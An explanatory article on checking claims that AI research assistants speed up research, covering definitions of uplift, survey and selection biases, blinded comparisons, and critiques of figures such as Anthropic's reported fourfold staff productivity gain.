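# Validating self-reported productivity and blinded preference results for AI research assistants

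## What is claimed for AI research assistants and how such claims are tested

An AI research assistant is an AI system that does or helps with research, for example by reading papers, proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments or writing up results. As of late 2026, the large AI companies sell these systems to laboratories and use them heavily in their own research. Many users report that the assistants make them several times faster, and in some comparisons experts have preferred AI-written research to human work. Neither result is easy to check, because a researcher cannot do the same task for the first time both with and without the AI, and an expert can prefer research that later turns out to be wrong.

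### A working day with an assistant

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announced one such product. Its main component is an agent, an AI model that plans and carries out a task over many steps. The agent comes with more than 60 ready-made skills and connections to scientific tools and databases, and it can start other agents to do parts of a task. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations.

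Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses Claude Science to study how thousands of small inherited variants combine to shape a person's risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. A day in such a laboratory might include the following steps, which are real, although their order here is invented. In the morning, a researcher asks in plain language for evidence that bears on a set of genetic findings, and the assistant searches databases that the researcher would otherwise have to query one by one. It returns a list of possible next analyses with reasons and references. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, quotes Francis as saying that the list very often contains his own top three ideas and a couple that he had not thought of. The researcher picks one. The assistant drafts a plan, asks permission before using the laboratory's computing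 cluster, submits the job and returns a figure with the code behind it. The researcher spends the afternoon checking the work, which includes having the assistant re-examine its own output, reading the code and dropping an analysis that has produced nothing useful. The assistant occasionally refuses a request, and its biosecurity safeguards blocked some of the team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours.

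People inside the AI companies rely on agents more heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

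The agents are improving quickly and unevenly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Between August and October, they succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. A speed-up measured on monitoring jobs is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up in writing serving code.

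### Two kinds of evidence

The first kind of evidence is users' own reports of how much faster or more productive they are. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median reported speed-up was threefold, according to Angels Den. Researchers call this factor uplift, meaning how much AI changes a person's work compared with the same person working without it. There are several kinds of uplift, and they can differ a good deal. In the same survey, the median reported gain in the *value* of work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

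In the second kind, experts compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. In a Stanford study, for instance, researchers who read project proposals this way rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

Self-reports and blind comparisons have different weaknesses. A self-report covers real work in its real setting, but the user has to imagine how the work would have gone without the AI, and people can misjudge this badly. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarises a METR trial from early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. A blind comparison avoids this problem because the rater can see actual human work. However, it measures how a piece of work strikes a reader, not how long the work took or whether its conclusions are true.

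Some widely quoted figures belong to neither kind, though they look like evidence of a speed-up. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This measures input to research, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a day to the total. Other figures are forecasts. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The figure comes from a question that asked 250 people to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). It records scientists' expectations of an acceleration that nobody has yet observed.

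### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a researcher finishes an analysis in two days with an AI assistant and says it would have taken ten days without one. The two days are on record, but the ten are a guess at the counterfactual, the time the same analysis would have taken without the assistant, which nobody can observe. The claimed fivefold uplift depends on that guess. If the analysis would actually have taken six days, the uplift was threefold.

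A control group consists of people or tasks that go without the AI under otherwise similar conditions. It lets evaluators use observations instead of guesses to estimate how long work would have taken without the AI. If twenty comparable analyses without the assistant took six days on average, six days is a reasonable estimate.

If researchers choose which analyses to give to the AI, the tasks done with and without it may not be comparable, because they will probably give the AI the ones it does well and leave the awkward ones in the control group. Randomisation prevents this by using a coin toss, before the work starts, to decide which tasks get AI. This roughly balances the two groups on difficulty and every other feature of the tasks, including those that nobody thought to record. The remaining difference between the groups is the effect of the AI plus some luck, and the luck shrinks as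 the number of tasks grows.

Without randomization, results are prone to selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks observed differ from the ones of interest. For example, in *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) recounts how he stopped fighting Anthropic's model Claude and let it find problems suited to its abilities. This may well be a sensible way to do physics, but a speed-up on problems picked to suit the tool will probably be larger than the speed-up on the problems a physicist originally had in mind.

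Published success stories are selected in a similar way. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) describes immunologists who had spent months on a puzzling change in human immune cells before the model identified the likely mechanism within minutes. OpenAI warns that its cases are curated and are "not a systematic sample". The time saved in this one case doesn't indicate the average across all the cases in which scientists tried the model.

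Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, a repost of a METR notice, describes developers who declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. These developers were plausibly the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks it underestimated the speed-up.

Comparisons of quality also need blinding, which means keeping raters from knowing which work came from AI. A rater who knows that an AI wrote a literature review may mark it down out of distrust or up out of enthusiasm. Labelling the reviews "A" and "B" is a first step, but a rater may still recognise the AI's prose.

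Such comparisons usually produce a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose the AI's work over the alternative. Choosing at random would give a rate of about 50%. The rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen work is, so an AI whose reviews are only very slightly better every time could score 100%.

Would another hundred comparisons give 60% again? A confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have moved the figure. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For a preference rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, a common approximation is

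*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If experts choose one side in 60 of 100 comparisons, the confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so they may have only a faint preference. If they choose it in 12 of 20, also 60%, the interval runs from about 39% to 81%, so the result doesn't establish which side they favour.

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation, but not for the analyst's choices or for bias in who was sampled. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been gaining on a combined index of AI tests at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR varied its choices in the analysis, the estimate itself moved between 1.1 and 2.9. Similarly, a survey of enthusiasts can produce a very narrow interval around a wrong estimate because the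 people sampled are unrepresentative.

### Who uses the numbers, and who reports them

AI companies use uplift figures to judge how dangerous their own research is becoming, because AI that helps build better AI could create a feedback loop. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, and that developers treat such automation as a key capability to monitor.

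Small differences in estimated speed-up can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No current method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier Anthropic risk report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) judged to be little evidence about the overall risk.

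*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, including staff surveys, partly so that policymakers can decide what companies should have to report. It recommends using several together because no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

Forecasters use uplift in their timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. A thread that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong discusses one developer's report that heavy users among its staff put their uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3. The thread's writer argues that such numbers, if accurate, would mean that even the most aggressive published scenarios had underestimated progress, but suspects that they are inflated. Forecasters who can't tell whether the numbers are accurate don't know whether to revise their timelines.

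These claims also matter to people deciding how to spend money. R&D World lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna among the early users of Claude Science. Angels Den, writing for founders and early investors, cites METR's threefold figure to warn about the claims that start-ups are based on. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, told Mackenzie that laboratory heads short of grants might turn to AI instead of hiring new scientists.

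Many of those who publish the numbers have a stake in them, and they usually do not hide it. Anthropic sells Claude Science, and its announcement of the product includes Francis's statement that certain analyses now take roughly one-tenth of the time. Francis's group independently checked the results of those analyses, which supports their accuracy, but the time saving is Francis's own estimate. Anthropic gave Francis early access to the product, but Francis was still frank about its faults. *Science at the Frontier* lists OpenAI as an affiliation for all three of its authors on the first page. Chan and colleagues observe that organisations will readily share strong test results for marketing and recruiting, and may omit weak ones.

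A company can also have an interest in reporting a low uplift, because in a risk assessment a high one brings it closer to its own warning thresholds. Outside evaluators work under constraints too. By Bot Mutiny's account, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it worked on data that the company controlled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers. Such interests are a reason to ask which results were left out, though they do not make a figure wrong.

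### The order of the checks

The order of the checks on a claim matters because each builds on the last. The first is to define the quantity being measured, since "three times faster" may refer to one task, a whole job, or the value of the output, and later tests can't succeed if it is unclear what they are testing. The second is to audit the report itself to establish who responded, who didn't, and what respondents were asked to imagine.

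The user's estimate must then be checked against independent evidence. Comparison with a control group is best. Where nobody has run a trial, records of work such as code changes and time logs can be used, though they leave more room for error. METR (2026) plans to keep using experiments, records and questionnaires together, since each has known faults. If the claim concerns quality, raters must not know the source of the work they judge, and someone must then check what results the preferred work produces, for instance by running the experiment that a winning proposal describes.

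Inferences about the pace of research as a whole make sense only after that. Liao and colleagues caution that gains in some scientific tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but it expects that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

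## Deciding which quantity a claimed speed-up refers to

"Four times more productive" can refer to at least six quantities. It may describe how much faster a person does the tasks they had before AI, or how much faster they do today's tasks. It may describe the value of their output, or the extra speed or extra staff that an employer would value as much as the AI. Sometimes it is only a guess based on the AI's share of the work. For the same person in the same week, some of these numbers can be four times as large as others.

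### A worked week

Suppose a researcher without AI spends her 40-hour week on four data analyses of 10 hours each. Her group would also like some dashboards, web pages that let colleagues explore the data. But a dashboard takes 20 hours and is worth only 0.15 of an analysis, so she builds none. With an AI research assistant, an analysis takes 8 hours and a dashboard takes 1. Her group has no use for more than eight dashboards a week, so she builds eight and still does four analyses, which again fills her 40 hours.

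Her speed uplift is how many times longer a set of tasks would take without AI, so it depends on which tasks are in the set. METR (2026) separates old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day before AI is available, from new tasks, which the same person does knowing that AI is an option. Her old tasks are the four analyses, which took 40 hours and now take 32, so her uplift on old tasks is 40/32 = 1.25. Her new tasks are the four analyses and the eight dashboards. Together they would take 4 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 200 hours without AI and take 40 with it, so her uplift on new tasks is 200/40 = 5.

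Value uplift compares the value of her output with and without AI over the same period. The old week was worth four analyses and the new one is worth 4 + 8 × 0.15 = 5.2, so her value uplift is 1.3. If she reports that AI makes her five times faster, she is right about how long her present tasks would take by hand, but a reader would be badly wrong to conclude that the laboratory now gets five weeks of research out of each week.

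Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the three definitions for any number of tasks. Let *t* be the hours that a task takes and *x* the number of times the person does it, with the subscript 0 for the period before AI and 1 for the period after. Then

uplift on old tasks = Σ*t*₀*x*₀ / Σ*t*₁*x*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ*t*₀*x*₁ / Σ*t*₁*x*₁

value uplift = *u*(*x*₁) / *u*(*x*₀)

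where Σ adds up all the tasks and *u* is the value of everything the person gets done. The last formula needs a natural unit of value, such as profit or the number of papers. Where none exists, Cunningham and Whitfill compare times instead, and ask how much longer the person would need without AI to produce something equally valuable. The researcher would need 52 hours, enough for 5.2 analyses, to match what she now produces in 40. This again gives 1.3.

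### Why value uplift usually lies in between

If she chooses her tasks sensibly, her value uplift is at least 1.25. With AI, she could have kept doing only analyses and finished five a week, a quarter more than before. She chose a different mix of tasks, so that mix should be worth at least as much.

The ratio of the new week's value to the old week's cannot exceed 5 either. Her new week would take 200 hours by hand, so before AI she could have done a fifth of it, 0.8 of an analysis and 1.6 dashboards, in 40 hours. She chose to do four analyses instead. A fifth of the new week is therefore worth no more than the old week, and the whole new week is worth no more than five old weeks. Economists have long used this argument to bound changes in the cost of living, with prices in place of hours.

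The argument assumes that she knows how much AI helps with each task and that she is trying to maximise value. Its general form also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

The bounds can be far apart. METR's example is a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If AI cuts the time per pull request from one hour to half an hour, the uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones. If AI cuts it from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and value rises by 124% under one assumption about how documents and code combine.

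How much value a faster task adds depends on how well it can replace other work. The economist Tom Cunningham works out the limits in a draft. Suppose AI makes a person β times faster at tasks that used to take up a share *s* of working time. According to Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, output then grows by a factor between

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/β) and β.

The lower limit applies when the person needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, so that the slow tasks limit total output. The upper limit applies when doing more of the fast task is as valuable as doing anything else. For a fivefold speed-up on a tenth of a person's time, the gain could be as little as 9% or as much as 400%. It is about 17% if the person keeps spending a tenth of the time on that task. So even if we know the exact speed-up on a task, we know very little about its value.

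Suppose the researcher doesn't choose sensibly and, because she enjoys building dashboards, makes 24 of them in 24 hours, which leaves time for only two analyses. This week's work would take 2 × 10 + 24 × 20 = 500 hours by hand, so her uplift on new tasks rises to 12.5. But her group still uses only eight dashboards, so her week is worth 2 + 8 × 0.15 = 3.2 analyses, down from four, and her value uplift is 0.8. She could truthfully report a twelvefold speed-up while producing a fifth less value than before AI.

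People can misallocate their time because they act on the speed-up they think they get, which may differ from the real one, and because employers find it hard to reward the right choices. They may also spend time on tasks where AI is still slow for them because they expect to learn. METR warns that such factors could even make the uplift on new tasks smaller than on old ones.

### Work done only because AI made it cheap

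The dashboards were built only because AI made them quick to build. Cunningham compares this with cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while other cars keep their prices. Someone who was going to buy a Toyota now gets a better car, but is not richer by the full difference between the old prices. METR borrows the comparison for its term "Cadillac task", which means a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest.

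Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would take eight hours by hand. The speed-up on those reviews is roughly a hundred times, but it does not turn his eight-hour day into a sixteen-hour one, because he would not otherwise have spent eight hours a day on them. *Formal Uplift* gives a similar example, in which one of its two authors began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that he had built almost none before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the months they would have taken him.

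People's choices also set upper and lower bounds on the value of such a task. Before AI, the researcher would not spend 20 hours, the time two analyses took, on a dashboard, so a dashboard is worth at most two analyses. Now she spends one hour on it, the time an eighth of an analysis takes, so if she is choosing well, it is worth at least an eighth of an analysis. Kwa (2026) uses the second argument to set a minimum value for the "barely useful" code that people at METR now produce, such as a diagram of all the dependencies between the tasks in a project.

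Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Fewer errors are a real benefit, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so the four-year estimate is a poor measure of what the company gained.

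Epoch AI, a research group, treats its estimates of unaided working time as an upper bound on time saved because, it notes, engineers would build less or build differently without AI. It used AI models to judge how long the changes made to OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated unaided work.

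### Speed, staff and share of the work

The remaining quantities usually describe a whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines serial labour acceleration using a hypothetical in which all employees lose their AI tools but do everything faster by the same factor, including meetings, thinking and writing. The serial labour acceleration is the factor at which the company would be indifferent between this hypothetical and its present situation.

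For the researcher in the example, the factor is 1.3, the same as her value uplift, because she would finish 5.2 analyses a week at 1.3 times her old speed. A company's figure may differ from the average its employees report for themselves. If programmers write code twice as fast but their colleagues approve it no faster, much of the extra code will be left waiting for approval.

Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company, without AI, would have to grow to be as well off as it is now, if the people it added had the same mix of skills and knowledge. Greenblatt considers a parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial one of the same size, because ten people cannot finish a one-person job in a tenth of the time and have to keep one another informed. The same AI will therefore usually have a higher parallel figure than serial figure. For example, a team might judge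 that its tools help as much as working 1.5 times as fast, and also as much as having twice as many people.

Greenblatt also defines *current work acceleration*, which is how much more slowly the company would have done last week's work without AI. This is the company-wide version of uplift on new tasks, and Cadillac tasks inflate it in the same way.

The share of work done by AI is the easiest of these quantities to count, but it is the hardest to interpret because it depends on how the work is measured. If the assistant builds the researcher's dashboards entirely by itself and gets no credit for the analyses, its share is 67% by number of finished pieces (8 of 12), 80% by the hours the work would have taken by hand (160 of 200), and 23% by value (1.2 of 5.2).

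Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic. Although people write only a fifth of the code, they are not necessarily five times as productive, because they still direct and review the rest, coding is only part of their job, and some of the code would not exist if a person had to write it.

### What "4x" meant at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote that it had asked technical staff about the "productivity uplift" they got from the model compared with having no AI at all, and that the average answer was "on the order of 4×". The company took the figure seriously and called it consistent with its own experience, but cautioned that uplift on individual tasks does not translate into an equal gain in research progress.

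Greenblatt objected that readers could not tell what the number measured. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity uplift, what it had asked its staff or how long they had spent answering. It was also unclear whether the company believed in a fourfold gain or was only reporting what employees had said.

One straightforward reading of the claimed speed-up was a serial labour acceleration of 4, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely. He guessed, with what he described as low confidence and precision, that the factor was about 1.55 for technical work as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. If he came to believe the true factor was 4, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

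The two figures may be consistent. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written shortly before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt wrote that engineers at the leading companies might correctly say their current work would take anywhere from 3 to 20 times as long without AI. But if asked what increase in their own speed would be as useful as having the tools, they should say about 1.6 times. He attributed the gap to people moving towards lower-value tasks that AI does quickly and taking on tasks they lacked the skills to do alone. He added that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less well understood, which a comparison of times does not measure.

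METR guessed in May that staff who answer Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, and so overestimate their gain. Anthropic has since given more detail about the survey, first in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and then, in June, in *When AI builds itself*. *When AI builds itself* describes the fourfold figure as the median respondent's estimate of output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower" but finds the overall claim plausible.

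This clarifies the question. If respondents understood it this way, they left out projects that exist only because of AI, and the answer is closer to uplift on old tasks than Greenblatt and METR had feared. But "output" could still mean the amount of work or its value. "Kinds of projects" is also loose, because people can shift towards tasks that take little effort within a project. A researcher who now runs thirty extra checks on every analysis is still doing the same kind of project, although nobody would have run most of those checks by hand.

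METR questioned an earlier estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who put the effect of the Claude chatbot on overall productivity at roughly 17%. They had applied the time savings in individual conversations, about fivefold, to whole categories of work. METR replied that a fivefold saving on the paragraphs people choose to have Claude translate does not make all translation five times faster. If people shift enough of their work between tasks within a category, the observed tasks can show a very large speed-up with almost no gain in value.

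Other estimates of serial labour acceleration are also well below 4. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research labour. Kwa argues for a higher figure at Anthropic, based on growth in the code its staff produce. He puts it probably above 2 and perhaps around 2.5, counting only the gains from coding agents. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that a factor of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush notes that most of the apparent growth disappears if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value.

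Anthropic's 4x most likely refers to speed on work close to what its staff were already doing. Nothing published supports treating it as serial labour acceleration.

### Wording the question

Survey designers can avoid most of this confusion by wording each question so that it can refer to only one quantity. METR has the impression that respondents commonly think about speed even when the designers care about value, so a question about value should say explicitly that the person could have chosen different tasks without AI. Every question should also state its baseline, because "without AI" and "without the newest model" give very different answers.

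Respondents may not distinguish between two quantities even when a survey words its questions carefully. METR asked its respondents how long they would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need in their place. It expected higher answers to the question about copies, because dividing work among people requires extra coordination, but did not clearly find them. Respondents may have overlooked that coordination.

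In the table below, the wording for value follows METR's survey, and those for serial and parallel labour acceleration follow Greenblatt's definitions.

| Quantity | Model wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on old tasks | Think of the tasks you did in a typical week before you used AI. How many hours did they take then, and how many would the same tasks take with AI now? | Any gain from moving to other work. People who have never done the job without AI cannot answer. |
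| Speed uplift on new tasks | List the tasks you finished last week and the hours they took. How many hours would exactly these tasks have taken you without AI? | Whether you would have done them at all. For tasks beyond your own skills, no sensible number exists. |
| Value uplift | Suppose you had no AI and could choose different tasks. How many months would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's? | Whose view of value counts, and any faults in the work that come to light later. |
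| Serial labour acceleration | Suppose all staff lost AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast. At what X would the company do as well as it does now? | Computing power and other inputs to research, so X is not the speed-up of research itself. Few employees see enough of the company to judge. |
| Parallel labour acceleration | Suppose all staff lost AI but the company gained more people with the same mix of skills and knowledge. How many times its present size would it need to be to do as well as now? | The cost of finding and training these people. Respondents may also forget the time lost to coordination. |
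| Share of work done by AI | What percentage of the lines of code that your team merged last month did AI write? | The time people spent on instructions and review, the worth of the code, and whether anyone would have written it without AI. |

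## Checking a survey of time saved

A clearly worded question can still get misleading answers. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, they may misremember how they worked before AI, and a few extreme answers can raise the average. METR's survey from February to April 2026 is a good one to practise on because METR described how it found its 349 respondents and which answers it excluded, and looked for reasons to doubt its own results.

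### Who was asked and who answered

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. This was a convenience sample, meaning METR surveyed people it could reach instead of drawing names at random from a defined population. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts.

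A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply are like those who don't, but in a survey about AI they may well differ. Suppose that 40% of programmers produce 2.5 times as much value with AI and the other 60% produce 1.2 times as much, so the median uplift is 1.2. If 3.5% of the first group and 1% of the second answer the survey, the overall response rate is 2%, but 70% of the answers come from the first group and the survey's median is 2.5.

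METR suspects that people who start and finish a long survey may have thought a lot about AI or may hold unusual views on it. Half of its respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Respondents who used AI more, had used it for longer or worked at start-ups reported larger gains. The median reported gain therefore depends on who is in the sample, and it would probably have been lower with fewer Claude Code users.

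OpenAI's survey for *Science at the Frontier* used an even more selective sample. Its 251 participants had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then opted into a survey about AI, as EconoTimes points out. Almost all of them expected AI to lead to discoveries sooner. In a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, only 23% thought AI was currently having a positive effect on research and 31% thought its effect was negative, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The choice of respondents cannot explain the whole difference, because one poll was about the present and the other about the future, but it would still be rash to treat the 251 as typical scientists.

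An auditor should ask how many people were invited to take the survey, how many answered, and how those who answered compare with those who did not on something known about both groups. Companies that survey their own staff can make this comparison using their records of how much each employee uses AI. If those who answered use it twice as heavily as those who did not, the company can give more weight to the light users' answers.

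### What respondents had to work out

METR asked one question about speed (median 3) and three about value (medians from 1.4 to 2). One value question was about time, another was about copies of oneself, and the third was about the fraction of their work's value that respondents would have produced without AI.

METR meant its questions about time and about the fraction to measure the same quantity. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that a month without AI yields half the value. The two sets of answers differed noticeably. If a change of wording can change people's answers this much, they are probably estimating on the spot. METR was also surprised that speed and value did not differ by more. It had expected many cases like an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone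 produces a speed uplift of 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, with very little extra value.

The recall period matters too. METR's main questions covered the previous month, but it also asked people to estimate their value uplift in March 2025 and to forecast it for March 2027. The medians were 1.3 for 2025, 2 for 2026 and 2.5 for 2027. This rise is weak evidence of a trend, because the same people gave all three figures in one sitting, and anyone who believes that AI is improving quickly will naturally give rising numbers. METR notes that 1.3 fits what developers in its early-2025 trial believed about their own speed. Those developers were mistaken, so the match shows only that beliefs about early 2025 have stayed the same.

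Anthropic (2025) asked people to remember further back. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They reported that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered five bands for the share of work a year earlier, such as "0-20%" and "20-40%". Employees who had used AI for 1% and 19% of their work would have ticked the same box, so the 28% is a rough figure even if everyone remembered perfectly.

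Anthropic described the change in productivity as a two- to threefold increase. That is correct for the gain over working without AI, which rose from 20% to 50%, but output per person rose only 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5 times the level without AI. Readers should check whether a survey reports the gain or the total. A "100% gain" is a "twofold uplift", and readers can easily mistake a 150% gain, which is a 2.5-fold uplift, for a 1.5-fold one.

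OpenAI asked scientists how long the same amount of work, at the same quality, would have taken without AI. The answers averaged 1.9 times as long across eight kinds of scientific work. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that the factor was close to 3 for coding and 2 for coming up with ideas. An average over kinds of work ignores how much time each kind takes, so it doesn't measure the uplift on a scientist's whole week. Suppose a biologist spends 2 hours a week coding, at an uplift of 3, and 38 hours at the bench, where AI makes no difference. The biologist does 44 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, which is an uplift of 1.1, although the simple average of 3 and 1 is 2.

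In a Google survey described in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), over 600 scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. On a 40-hour week that is an uplift of about 1.2, since the same work would take about 47 hours without AI. An uplift of 1.9 on the whole week would save 36 hours. Both results could be right if AI helps with only about 8 hours of work a week, because an uplift of 1.9 on those hours saves roughly 7. Anyone quoting the 1.9 therefore needs to know how many hours it covers.

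OpenAI's 98% figure comes from a question about a hypothetical ten-year discovery, so respondents had nothing to remember. According to EconoTimes, 72% expected AI to bring the discovery forward by at least three years, and 22% by seven or more.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

To say how much time AI saved, a person must estimate how long the work took and how long it would have taken without AI. Psychologists have found systematic errors in both kinds of estimate.

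Richard Block, Peter Hancock and Dan Zakay (2010) pooled more than a hundred experiments on time perception. When people estimated afterwards how long a task had lasted, they tended to give longer estimates for tasks that demanded more thought. If this carries over to AI, a researcher would remember four hours of writing difficult code as longer than four hours of supervising an agent, and the AI would seem to have saved time when it had only saved effort.

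People's expectations can also distort their memories. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study-skills course that did little for them. The students later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them before the course, and so believed that they had improved. Students on the waiting list did not show this bias. An engineer who is sure that AI has transformed the job may similarly recall the old way of working as slower than it was, especially when a survey asks about a year ago.

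Other errors can make the saving look too small. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. They predicted an average of about 34 days and took more than 55. People who imagine doing a task without AI may likewise forget the wrong turns and interruptions, and guess too short a time. So we can't tell from psychology alone whether a survey overstates or understates the saving. The best direct evidence is METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the saving from AI by 40 percentage points on average.

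People can also easily leave out the time that AI adds. Anthropic found that some employees reported spending significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They said they had to debug and clean up its code and work to understand code they hadn't written. About 45% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said that checking or correcting the AI's answers limited its value, according to 许. Someone who remembers that the assistant wrote an analysis in ten minutes but forgets the two hours spent checking it will overstate the time saved.

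For some work, respondents have no earlier experience to recall. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this comes to about 16% of everything they did. This work included dashboards, documentation, extra testing and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. An engineer who has never built a dashboard unaided can only guess how long it would have taken.

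### Incentives and who was watching

METR paid about 70% of its respondents an average of $200 each. Payment can attract people with no special interest in AI, which makes a sample less one-sided. But it doesn't ensure careful answers, and many participants complained of survey fatigue.

Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire asks for the respondent's name and team. The questions are about Claude, Anthropic's main product, so an employee who gets little from it has to tell their employer so under their own name. This may not have changed many answers, and an engineer might equally play down the gains for fear of looking replaceable. But an anonymous form or an outside surveyor would have removed the doubt. Greenblatt of Redwood Research recommends that all AI companies use an outside surveyor.

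Respondents to OpenAI's survey had free access to the product they were assessing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) notes that the company published the 1.9 figure alongside its plans to expand that access. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

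### Averages and outliers

Uplift answers usually spread out far more at the top than at the bottom, so the choice of average makes a large difference. Suppose five researchers report uplifts of 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 20. The median, the middle answer, is 3. The ordinary mean is 6.3, mostly because of the person who answered 20. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root:

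geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The geometric mean here is the fifth root of 900, or about 3.9. It suits cases in which people err by a factor, so that they double the true number as often as they halve it. METR thinks this is plausible for its own data.

None of the three averages is right for every purpose. If each member of a team produces the same amount without AI and the team's output is the sum of theirs, the team's uplift is the ordinary mean of the members' uplifts, and a genuine answer of 20 should count in full. But one exaggerated answer distorts the mean more than it distorts the other two averages. A survey should therefore publish the full distribution of answers, or at least the median, the mean and the highest few answers.

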